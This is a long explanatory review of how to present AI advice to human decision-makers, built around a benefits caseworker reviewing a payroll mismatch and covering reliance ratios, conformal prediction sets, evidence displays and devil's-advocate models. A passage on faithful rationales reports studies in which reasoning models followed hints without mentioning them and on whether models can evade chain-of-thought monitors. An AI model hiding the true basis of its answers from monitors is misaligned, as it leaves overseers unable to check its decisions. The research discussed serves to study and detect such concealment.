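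Judging first made no overall difference to accuracy. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. That block was unusual because the AI was always wrong and the sound and its on-screen picture came from different recordings. With 24 people in each group, the difference is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that judging first reliably protects people from bad advice.

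The first judgments showed that the problem was physicians abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their unaided accuracy stayed roughly level throughout, so the recordings had not become much harder. The physicians' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves rather than the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without being asked about it specifically.

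Judging first may still help people decide whether a system deserves their trust. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed the development of a tool that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. The team could show clinicians a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment. Technical explanations of the model had not satisfied the clinicians, but they came to trust predictions they could check against their own assessments with a simple graph. The case study covered nine infants and did not test whether the clinicians' trust made their decisions more accurate.

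A more demanding design requires people to give their reasoning as well as their answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people managed a simulated investment portfolio with two AI assistants. One recommended funds to buy. The other asked for a written plan and inserted comments into it. Participants spent an average of 17.5 minutes with the commenting assistant, including 8.4 minutes writing the plan, compared with 8.6 minutes with the recommending one.

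About 45% of trades with the recommending assistant came directly from its suggestions. With the commenting assistant, 23% of trades departed from the person's original plan. Portfolios became slightly more diversified across countries with comments and across industries with recommendations. The study was small and used no significance tests, so those differences may mean little. Comments did not always make people more critical. One participant said, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy."

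Eleven people preferred recommendations and ten preferred comments. When Miller described a similar choice to an audience of more than 100, all but three preferred the adviser who critiques their ideas. Some of them might like that adviser less if they had to write the plan themselves.

### Two reliance ratios

An office can use first judgments to check how well its caseworkers handle disagreement with the AI. *Correct reliance on the AI* is the rate at which caseworkers switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Correct self-reliance* is the rate at which they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

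Suppose a caseworker was initially wrong and the model right on 20 claims, and the caseworker switched to the model's answer on 14 of them. Correct reliance on the AI is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70. On 10 other claims, the caseworker was initially right and the model wrong, and the caseworker kept the right answer on 4. Correct self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. This caseworker takes good advice fairly often but gives up too many correct answers.

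Seeing the model's answers still helped. The caseworker was right on 18 of the 30 claims, compared with 10 if they had kept every first answer and 20 if they had always accepted the model's answer. This can't be determined from either ratio alone, because the result also depends on how many cases of each type there are. The ratios are also imprecise with so few cases. Four out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.69.

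The emergency experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues produced almost the reverse pattern. Clinicians who had already answered when a recommendation appeared corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers after correct advice, a ratio of 0.23, and kept 29 of 31 correct answers after incorrect advice, a ratio of 0.94. Their high self-reliance is weak evidence of good judgment, because they rarely changed their answers whether the advice was correct or not.

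Both ratios, like the random checks, depend on properly investigated claims. With three possible actions, the caseworker and the model can also disagree and both be wrong, and neither ratio includes those cases.

### Choosing for the housing-benefit case

For claims like this one, the evidence somewhat favours showing the case for and against each action and withholding the recommendation. The office does not yet know how accurate its model is, and a lower threshold for suspension would harm tenants. If the random checks later show that the model is right far more often than the caseworkers, withholding its recommendation will be harder to defend. The extra time seems manageable, since the 20-second difference in Benk and Miller's experiment would add 26 minutes a week across 80 claims, although real files take longer to read than word puzzles.

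The caseworker's first judgment is also worth collecting, mainly as a measurement. One click is enough, whereas a written plan like those in the investment study would take more than half of a fifteen-minute review. The caseworker has to click before the evidence display opens, because the model's choice of evidence can already point towards an answer.

If the recommendation never appears, the caseworker cannot rely on it, so the two ratios measure only agreement with a hidden answer. The software can still store the model's score of 0.62 for suspension and compare the caseworker's choices before and after the evidence appears. A caseworker who moves from requesting documents to suspending payment has probably responded to the evidence. If the wages turn out to belong to someone else with the same name, the evidence misled the caseworker even though no recommendation appeared, as it misled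 the people who priced the house.

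## Presenting options and their uncertainty

An office that withholds the AI's recommendation still has to decide which actions to show the caseworker. If there are only three, it can easily show them all. A doctor choosing among hundreds of possible diseases needs a shorter list, and needs to know how often such a list leaves out the right diagnosis.

### Building a list with a known error rate

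*Conformal prediction* turns a model's probabilities into a list of options, or *prediction set*, that includes the right option at a rate the designer chooses. That rate is the *coverage*. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual version, which has four steps:

1. Collect past cases that the model did not see in training and for which somebody has established the right option. These are the *calibration cases*.
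2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With *n* cases, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1) × coverage, rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every option in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

Suppose the office has 99 calibration claims and wants 90% coverage. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. If that score is 0.78, the list includes every action with a probability of at least 0.22. In the housing-benefit case, it includes "suspend payment" (0.62) and "request documents" (0.27) but leaves out "continue payment" (0.11).

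If the new claim resembles the 99 old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. Ninety of those ranks fall within the threshold, so the list includes the right action at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its lists will be long.

The argument fails if new claims differ from old ones, for example because the office has started receiving payroll data from a new source. It can also fail if the office calibrates on the wrong claims. The 20 random checks a week come from the quick queue, so they would give the wrong threshold for the housing-benefit case, which is one of the 80 full reviews. The office would need properly investigated claims from that group.

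### What the guarantee does not cover

The 90% is an average over claims, so it does not give this claimant a 90% chance that the list is right. Coverage can also be much lower for some groups. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims involve a possible namesake, and the list includes the right action for 60% of those and 97.5% of the others. Overall coverage is

0.20 × 60 + 0.80 × 97.5 = 90%.

The office would meet its target even though the list left out the right action for four in ten of the people most likely to lose their rent by mistake.

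The figure is also an average over all the calibration sets the office might have collected. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, calibrated a model many times on different images of bowel tissue, aiming for 90% coverage. With only 10 images per calibration, 19% of the attempts gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, such shortfalls no longer occurred. For the office's 99 claims, the theoretical chance of such a shortfall is about 6%. If the office calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year, any shortfall caused by an unlucky sample will also last the year.

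Coverage also does not limit the harm from the final decision. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) point out that a list can include melanoma while the system still sends the patient to routine follow-up. They added a penalty for harmful actions in severe cases and tested the method on stored medical images. On chest X-rays, the share of severe cases that received a harmful action fell from 4.68% to 0.54%, but the average loss across all decisions, on a scale they set with clinicians, rose from 0.391 to 1.181.

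Their work also shows that results from a small subgroup are weak evidence of a low error rate. The system made no harmful errors in 42 cases of one type of skin cancer. Taken alone, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Li and Yu were testing many policies and groups at once, so they needed a stricter standard, which raised the upper limit to 21.6%. They therefore refused to certify that the rate was below 5%.

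A list of options can include too many as well as too few. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several experts had given the same cases. The sets reliably included the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

### Trials with people

A prediction set, which lists the answers a model considers plausible, can be offered as advice or used to limit what a person may choose. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested both uses with 2,751 members of the public, who made 194,407 judgments about which of 16 categories, such as dog or truck, a distorted photograph belonged to. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8% of the time.

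In the strict version, people had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could also pick "Other" and name a category outside it. People were more accurate in the strict version at all the competitive coverage levels. In the lenient version, they sometimes found the right answer when the set lacked it, but they more often answered wrongly when the set contained it.

If a strict set omits the right option, the user cannot choose it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied people who would have been right alone but fail because of the restriction. They show how to keep such failures below a chosen rate, and found a trade-off between preventing them and overall accuracy. A benefits office would struggle to defend these failures. If the record of someone with the same name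 raised the score for suspension to 0.95, the set would contain only suspension, and a strict screen would give the caseworker no other choice.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction sets as advice that people could ignore. In the main experiment, 450 people identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets, which varied in length but included the correct answer about as often as the three-answer lists did.

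Conformal sets led to more correct answers than the three-item lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, but did not make people consistently faster. In the emotion task, people scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-item lists, while the model's first choice was correct 67.2% of the time. The model alone also did better in the naming task. The sets helped most when they contained a single option, which is hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

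*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results from an online experiment. On easy images, conformal sets did no better than showing the model's top answer or a fixed number of answers, and sometimes did worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

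The benefit can also be uneven. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran three tasks with 600 people. In one, participants identified the occupation of a person in a photograph. Sets improved their odds of a right answer by different amounts depending on the pictured person's age, and the largest improvement was 1.26 times the smallest. Equalizing coverage across groups raised this ratio to 1.51 and also widened the gap between groups in the other two tasks.

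This happened because equal coverage requires longer lists for groups that are harder for the model to predict accurately, and longer lists help people less. The researchers recommend making the lists equally long instead. The lists for those groups would then omit the right option more often, so this seems acceptable only if people can choose something outside the list.

More recent work restricts people's choices across a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they put out a spreading wildfire one square at a time. An AI agent rated the burning squares, and players could choose only from those rated close to the best. At the best setting, players scored 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The meta-analyses by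 Vaccaro and colleagues found that beating the AI is unusual. However, the game was simple, the researchers picked the best of many settings, and the sets of allowed squares had no coverage guarantee.

In the housing-benefit case, a conformal set would save the caseworker almost no reading. It would also remove the option of continuing payment, which may be right if the wages belong to someone else. The method would be more useful for a longer list, such as the possible explanations for a payroll mismatch.

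### Options written by a language model

Conformal prediction as described above needs a fixed list of options with a probability for each. A language model that drafts options in its own words has no such list, and it may leave out the right action. Lists written by people can also leave it out. The office's three actions, for example, don't include asking the employer which insurance number it holds, although that might settle whose wages these are without involving the claimant.

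The office can estimate how often drafts are incomplete by running the model on past claims. If the right action is missing from 10 or more of the 99 calibration drafts, no shortlist made from the drafts can meet the 90% guarantee, however well the model ranks the actions. Asking the caseworker first may help. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes combining a person's initial list with the AI's, with safeguards against making the person's list worse. A simple version would let caseworkers add their own action when they record their first judgment.

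Every list should also include "none of these" and "do nothing". Caseworkers can use "none of these" to report a missing action, and if they choose it often, the office knows the lists are poor. "Do nothing" here means continuing payment, and including it makes caseworkers compare each intervention with leaving the claimant alone. Adding options to a conformal set cannot reduce its coverage, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

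The photograph experiment is evidence against offering a "none of these" option, which works much like "Other". But in that experiment the right answer was always one of 16 known categories, and the model performed better than the people. Forcing a choice is much harder to justify when the list may be incomplete.

The options included in a list also affect which one people choose. A *decoy* is an option that is worse than a similar one in every respect, which makes the similar one look better. For example, "suspend payment without sending a letter" could make suspension with a letter look considerate. A language model that has to produce five options when only three are sensible may write decoys without anyone intending it.

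People often favour options near the top of a written list, so the order matters. Sorting by probability would put suspension first and reveal the recommendation. Random order gives every option the same chance of being listed first and lets the office measure the effect of position, but it slows down people who use the same screen all day. For actions that recur on every claim, a fixed order from least to most disruptive is a reasonable compromise. It may favour continuing payment, but wrongly continuing a payment is usually less harmful than wrongly suspending one.

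*Framing* is the effect of wording on choice. For example, "protect public funds" and "stop the tenant's rent" can describe the same suspension. The office can reduce this effect by naming the standard actions itself and letting the model draft only the additions. Much of the research on decoys, order and framing comes from studies of shoppers, survey respondents and people choosing between gambles, so the effects on caseworkers could be larger or smaller.

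### Comparing options against criteria

A table of options against criteria makes decoys and gaps easier to spot. Medicine has an established format for such tables, the *Evidence-to-Decision framework* of the GRADE Working Group, an international collaboration on assessing medical evidence. *Ideometrics* traces the framework to a project that ran from 2011 to 2015. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) covers the version for health-system and public-health decisions.

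*Interventions to prevent, delay or reverse frailty in older people*, which describes the making of a clinical guideline, lists the criteria. They include whether the problem is a priority, how large the good and bad effects are, how certain the evidence is, how patients value the outcomes, and whether the option is affordable, acceptable and feasible. Other versions add fairness between groups. The table below adapts some of these criteria to the housing-benefit case and adds the missing action. Its entries are invented.

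| Criterion | Continue payment | Ask the employer | Request documents | Suspend payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable effects | Rent stays paid | May identify the worker; rent stays paid | May identify the worker; rent stays paid | Limits any overpayment |
| Undesirable effects | Overpayment grows if the wages are the claimant's | May reveal the claim to an employer | Worry and delay for the claimant | Arrears, possibly eviction, if the wages are someone else's |
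| Support in the file | Insurance number does not match | Identity is unclear | Identity is unclear | Name and birth date match |
| Staff time | None now | One call | A letter and a second review | A letter, and perhaps an appeal |
| Feasibility | Immediate | Depends on privacy rules | Depends on a reply | Immediate |

*Users' experiences with an interactive Evidence to Decision (iEtD) framework* argues for such tables on the grounds that people deciding without a structure may neglect some factors and overweight others. *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework*, a report on the framework's use by 15 international guideline panels, adds that groups rarely record these judgments systematically. Use by 15 panels is good evidence that the format is workable, but weaker evidence that it improves decisions.

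Guideline panels also write recommendations for whole groups of patients, while a caseworker has fifteen minutes for one claim. The office could fill in a table once for each common type of mismatch and have caseworkers correct only the entries that differ for their claim. It should not add the rows into a total, because a total needs weights, and whoever sets the weights may decide the claim before the caseworker opens the file.

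### Probabilities in words and numbers

A caseworker who sees probabilities can weigh the chance that an action is wrong against the harm it would do. Suppose the office rates the harm of a wrong suspension at 5, of wrongly continuing payment at 2, and of wrongly requesting documents at 1. The expected harms are

suspend payment: 0.38 × 5 = 1.90

continue payment: 0.89 × 2 = 1.78

request documents: 0.73 × 1 = 0.73

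Requesting documents does the least harm on average, even though the model rates suspension as more than twice as likely to be right. A person cannot do this calculation from a prediction set, because the set gives no probability for each option. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related criticism that the best way for a person to use a set is underdefined.

The calculation works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that suspension is right in 62% of the claims where the model gives it 0.62. Cresswell and colleagues note that modern neural networks do not produce calibrated probabilities by default. Checking calibration takes many claims. If suspension was right in 31 of the last 50 claims with a score near 0.62, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%. "Right in 31 of the last 50 similar claims" is therefore a better display than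 "0.62", because it shows the caseworker how few claims the figure is based on.

Words are vaguer than numbers, since one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. Hedged wording can also discourage people from taking good advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research in which it made people less confident and less willing to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. Numbers alone do not solve that problem. The same paper describes a study in which confidence information did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

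Wording also matters for prediction sets. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, a typical screen showed people the text "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the options. That sounds like a statement about the particular case, but "Lists made this way include the right answer about 92 times in 100" is closer to what the method guarantees.

In the housing-benefit case, the office cannot show the model's probabilities while withholding its recommendation, because anyone can see that 0.62 is the highest. It could instead show the harm ratings and record the probabilities without showing them, at least until it has investigated enough similar claims to check how well calibrated the probabilities are.

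## Presenting evidence and the AI's reasons

When the model's recommendation and probabilities are hidden, the caseworker has to decide from what the screen shows about the payroll entry. Some of that is *checkable evidence*, which the caseworker can inspect without relying on the model, such as a document, a measurement or a quotation linked to its source. A *stated rationale* is the system's account of why it reached its answer.

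Screens often mix the evidence with the AI's reasons. A note might read, "The claimant has probably started work, because the name and birth date match a payroll entry and insurance numbers often contain typing errors." The table breaks that note into its parts and adds the supporting documents.

| On the screen | What it is | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll entry beside the claim form, with both insurance numbers | Checkable evidence | The numbers differ, so somebody made an error or the wages are someone else's |
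| "The name and birth date match" | A summary of evidence | A true statement that leaves out the insurance number |
| "Insurance numbers often contain typing errors" | A reason without a source | Nothing about this entry until someone produces figures |
| "The claimant has probably started work" | The system's conclusion | Only what the system's output was |

Evidence can mislead too. Payroll records contain mistakes, a model that picks which documents to display can leave out the one that matters, and language models misquote. It is therefore safer to have ordinary software copy the fields directly from the source and link to the whole file.

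### The evidence matrix

Intelligence analysts have a method called *analysis of competing hypotheses* for comparing evidence with several explanations at once. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then takes one item of evidence at a time and marks whether it fits each hypothesis. Working along the rows makes it harder to collect support only for a favourite hypothesis.

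The analyst then sets aside items that fit every hypothesis, and looks for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour. The last check is whether the result depends on one or two items that could be wrong. For the payroll entry, a small matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Claimant's wages, recorded correctly | Claimant's wages, number mistyped by the employer | Someone else's wages |
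|---|---|---|---|
| Name and birth date match | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Insurance number differs | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Employer confirms the number from the worker's papers (not yet obtained) | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

The evidence on file rules out only the simplest of the three explanations. The other two fit the evidence equally well but call for opposite actions. The third row shows what would distinguish them, which is a good reason to ask the employer or request documents.

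Under the weight-of-evidence formula, the first row has zero weight if the office's program flags only entries with a matching name and birth date. Every flagged claim then has that match, whoever earned the wages, so the match's weight is ln(1 ÷ 1) = 0. The mismatched number is much stronger evidence, with a weight of about −2.5 in the earlier example.

The matrix leaves out how common each explanation is. If nine in ten flagged entries turn out to be the claimant's own, the odds before anyone looks at the number are 9 to 1. At the earlier example's mismatch rates of 5% and 60%, they become

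9 × (0.05 ÷ 0.60) = 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance that the wages are the claimant's.

A caseworker who merely counted marks could not tell this claim from one where the odds started at even and fell to 8%.

Controlled tests of the method have been discouraging. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without experience of intelligence analysis. In a 2018 study, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested 50 working analysts. Those who had just learned the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no set method. Correcting the estimates to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61%.

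A benefits office should therefore not expect a matrix to pick the right explanation, but filling one in may still be worth a minute of the caseworker's time as a way to find missing evidence. If a language model filled in the cells, each "fits" would be the model's judgment, and the caseworker would need to check it like any other stated reason.

### Evidence next to an explanation

People read evidence if it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system had judged wrongly. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw a verdict of true or false with a certainty score, and could click on the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

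One group saw the verdict and score without an explanation. Another read the system's reasons for its verdict, and a third read its reasons for being certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| Measure | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
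| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people who had them opened fewer documents. All but three of the 208 people still opened at least one. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the evidence was behind links to outside websites and only 10–28% of people clicked them. Putting the documents on the same screen probably explains some of the difference, though the tasks also differed.

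Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people assess an AI system's output whatever explanation they get. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it. In an earlier pilot, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task, although the pilot's question was closer to the one a caseworker faces.

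The researchers left out the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability. Several treated a document as more credible because it contained statistics. The screen should show which employer sent a payroll entry and when, or a caseworker may assume a figure is reliable because it is exact.

Other experiments find that explanations do little to help people spot wrong advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% confidence interval 0 to 33%). The gain came from participants accepting correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the gain as a better ability to distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

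An explanation can also distract people from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they reviewed an AI system's suggestions for a hospital's shift plan. Explanations drew their gaze away from the plan but did not change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were. Participants said they welcomed the explanations.

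Some evidence suggests that explanations help experts. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which explanations written by a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate, but their confidence aligned more closely with whether they were right. This could help an office decide which claims need a second look, as long as its caseworkers know enough to judge the explanations.

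### When the rationale persuades

The largest of these effects comes from a field experiment with real applications. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, and asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 entries to a global health competition. GPT-4 had assessed each entry against five criteria and recommended passing 20. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no advice, a bare recommendation on each criterion, or a recommendation with a written rationale. The table shows how often their decisions agreed with the model's.

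| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Screeners who never saw the model's recommendation agreed with it 54% of the time, which is the agreement to expect without any advice. The paper's overall figure of 67% includes these screeners, so it is not an acceptance rate. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding the rationale raised it by only two more.

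The effect was larger on matters of opinion than that small average suggests. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual criteria, such as whether the entrant had built a prototype, the rationale made no significant difference. When it did so on subjective criteria, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time, unaided screeners agreed only 24% of the time. The bare recommendation raised the rejection rate by 20 points and the rationale raised it by 32. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

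Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with ratings from outside judges to see whether the extra agreement did any harm. In the first version of the paper, people given recommendations without rationales chose better entries than both other groups. A revision, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners, and that adding rationales did not improve their choices. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that a later revision again found an improvement only for recommendations without rationales, and that rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no advice, but none finds that it is better than a recommendation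 alone.

The later paper, as Wright quotes it, attributes this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Mouse-click data from the first version are consistent with that. Among people who had a rationale, those who clicked more were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds, and the odds of passing the entry rose by 33% for every 2.7-fold increase in clicks. People who already disagreed may have clicked more to confirm their view, so the data do not prove that checking caused the overrides.

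Every screener could see the full application, so access to evidence did not prevent the effect. Time may be part of the reason, since a timer gave screeners two and a half minutes for an entire application, while the fact-checkers had up to five minutes for one claim and two documents. The office's three-minute reviews look much more like the screening task. Fluent notes on those 320 claims could lead reviewers to agree with the model more often without making them better at spotting a namesake.

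The experiment also weakens the case for withholding recommendations, since recommendations alone seem to have improved the screeners' choices. The housing-benefit case is different because it depends on a factual question, whose wages these are, which the caseworker has fifteen minutes to investigate.

### Graphs and reasoning cues

If long rationales discourage checking, a designer might present them as diagrams. In an *argument map*, boxes contain the premises and conclusions, and lines show which statements support or contradict each other. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a language model's rationale into such a map. Each box shows a short phrase, and hovering over it reveals the full text. In an experiment with 204 people, they compared maps with ordinary text that gave the same argument.

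On verbal reasoning questions, especially hard ones, people's trust matched the AI's correctness more closely with the map, but they found it more tiring and less satisfying. On questions about images, the map made their trust less accurate, but they found it more engaging and helpful. In both cases people preferred the format that made their trust less accurate, so an office should not choose its display by asking caseworkers which one they like.

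The map suits benefits claims because they consist mainly of text, but a dispute over one insurance number hardly needs it. It might help where a decision rests on a chain of rules, for example when deciding whether a lodger's rent counts as income. The map's size also matters. Participants in an earlier design study complained of clutter, and one suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a neat diagram can make poor reasoning look sound.

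A drawn or written rationale still supports a single answer. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) suggest treating a display as a collection of *reasoning cues*, each a single piece of information from an AI system that might affect how someone thinks. They designed eight for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These included unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. One prototype let physicians select a treatment and see the predicted risk that the patient would later need a second drug.

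The researchers interviewed and observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they worked through difficult cases. Some cues, for instance, helped the physicians resolve a contradiction in the patient's data, while others made them consider an alternative or settle on a plan. Physicians valued a cue when it concerned a choice that was open to judgment, suited what they were trying to do at that moment, and added to what they already knew.

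A study of 25 people thinking aloud can show where information enters their reasoning, but it is too small to show which cues would save patients. It can still help a designer by prompting them to ask whether each item on the screen is new to the user and relevant to the choice. "Name and birth date match" is not new to the caseworker, because that match is why they are reviewing the claim. How often past mismatches turned out to involve someone else would be new and relevant.

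### Whether the reasons are the real ones

A rationale is *faithful* if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the answer. A rationale can be accurate about the case but unfaithful. Suppose a model recommends suspension and cites the matching birth date, but would have recommended suspension for anyone at that address. The birth date does match, so a caseworker who checks the rationale against the file will find no error.

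Researchers test faithfulness by changing something in the input and seeing whether the answer changes. The best-known tests of *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, date from 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written steps mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

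Hints of that kind are easy to use, so a model can follow one without mentioning it. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* found that when a task is hard enough for a model to need its written steps, those steps are much more likely to reveal what it is doing. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date. The distinction between tasks that need written steps and tasks that don't is still useful, because comparing two insurance numbers takes little working, and a model could ignore a mismatch without any trace in its reasons.

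In Lane and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 first wrote out its reasoning, then a short explanation, and finally a score for each criterion. Each piece of text influenced what came after it, so the reasoning may well have affected the score. But Lane and colleagues stress that the reasoning was not a trace of how the model actually decided, and that the same prompt could produce a different assessment on another run. In some systems, the explanation is even less closely connected to the score. If one model calculates the 0.62 for suspension and a separate language model writes the note afterwards, the note may be little more than a guess at how the first model works.

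Even an unfaithful rationale can help the caseworker by pointing to a document worth opening. Faithfulness matters much more to someone checking whether the model treats people at certain addresses unfairly, because an unfaithful rationale can hide this.

### What a stored rationale proves

An auditor who finds a rationale in the decision record knows what the system produced. If the record also shows that the rationale appeared on the caseworker's screen before the decision, the record is good evidence of what the caseworker was told. But it does not establish how the model arrived at its score or that the caseworker read the rationale.

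The office should therefore save the exact text it displayed, since asking the model again may produce different reasons. It should also keep the AI's rationale separate from the evidence. If both go into one field called "reasons for decision", a later reader could mistake the remark about typing errors for something the office had established. The office should record the caseworker's own reasons in a third field.

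For the housing-benefit case, the simplest arrangement is to show the documents side by side, with the matrix if it proves useful. The rationale stays off the screen because a rationale for suspension would reveal the recommendation the office has chosen to withhold. If the software stores a rationale anyway, the record has to state that the caseworker never saw it.

To find out what affected the score, an auditor needs the original inputs and the same version of the model. The auditor can then change the insurance number so that it matches, keep everything else the same and run the model again, several times if its output varies. If suspension still scores 0.62, the mismatch did not affect the score on this claim, even if the stored rationale lists it as a reason for caution.

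## Presenting dissenting views

A caseworker who already believes the claimant has started work may overlook the differing insurance numbers, even with the documents side by side. A *dissenting view* is a case against the leading option. Here it is one sentence: the insurance number on the payroll entry is not the claimant's. The leading option is usually the AI's recommendation, but if the office hides that recommendation, it is the caseworker's initial choice.

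### A model told to object

The least demanding method is to instruct a language model to argue against the leading option. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes such an instruction for groups choosing between applicants. The model has to identify the group's favourite and give strong reasons for choosing a rival, in at most 75 words and without inventing facts. This adds one request to the model and less than a minute of reading.

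*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of a *devil's advocate*, a language model (GPT-3.5) that the researchers instructed to object. In the study, 120 groups of two or three people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw a separate AI model's prediction and discussed the case in a chat. The devil's advocate challenged either the AI model's prediction or the group's majority view, and did so either once, with three short criticisms at the start, or throughout the discussion.

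Only the version that challenged the AI throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). With four versions tested, one result whose confidence interval barely excludes zero could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had deliberately trained the AI without data on Black defendants who had few earlier offences. In the experiment, it was right about only 37.5% of those defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. None of the devil's advocates reliably stopped groups from following the AI's mistakes about the defendants missing from its training data. GPT-3.5 was given the AI's predictions but was not told about this gap, so it could not object more strongly where the AI was less accurate. Today's models would write better objections, but they would also need to be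 told about the gap.

Groups also learned to ignore a devil's advocate that repeated itself or kept asking about facts that weren't in the file. As with the argument maps, people's impressions were a poor guide to what worked. People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest, and they scored the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate.

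### Assigned and sincere dissent

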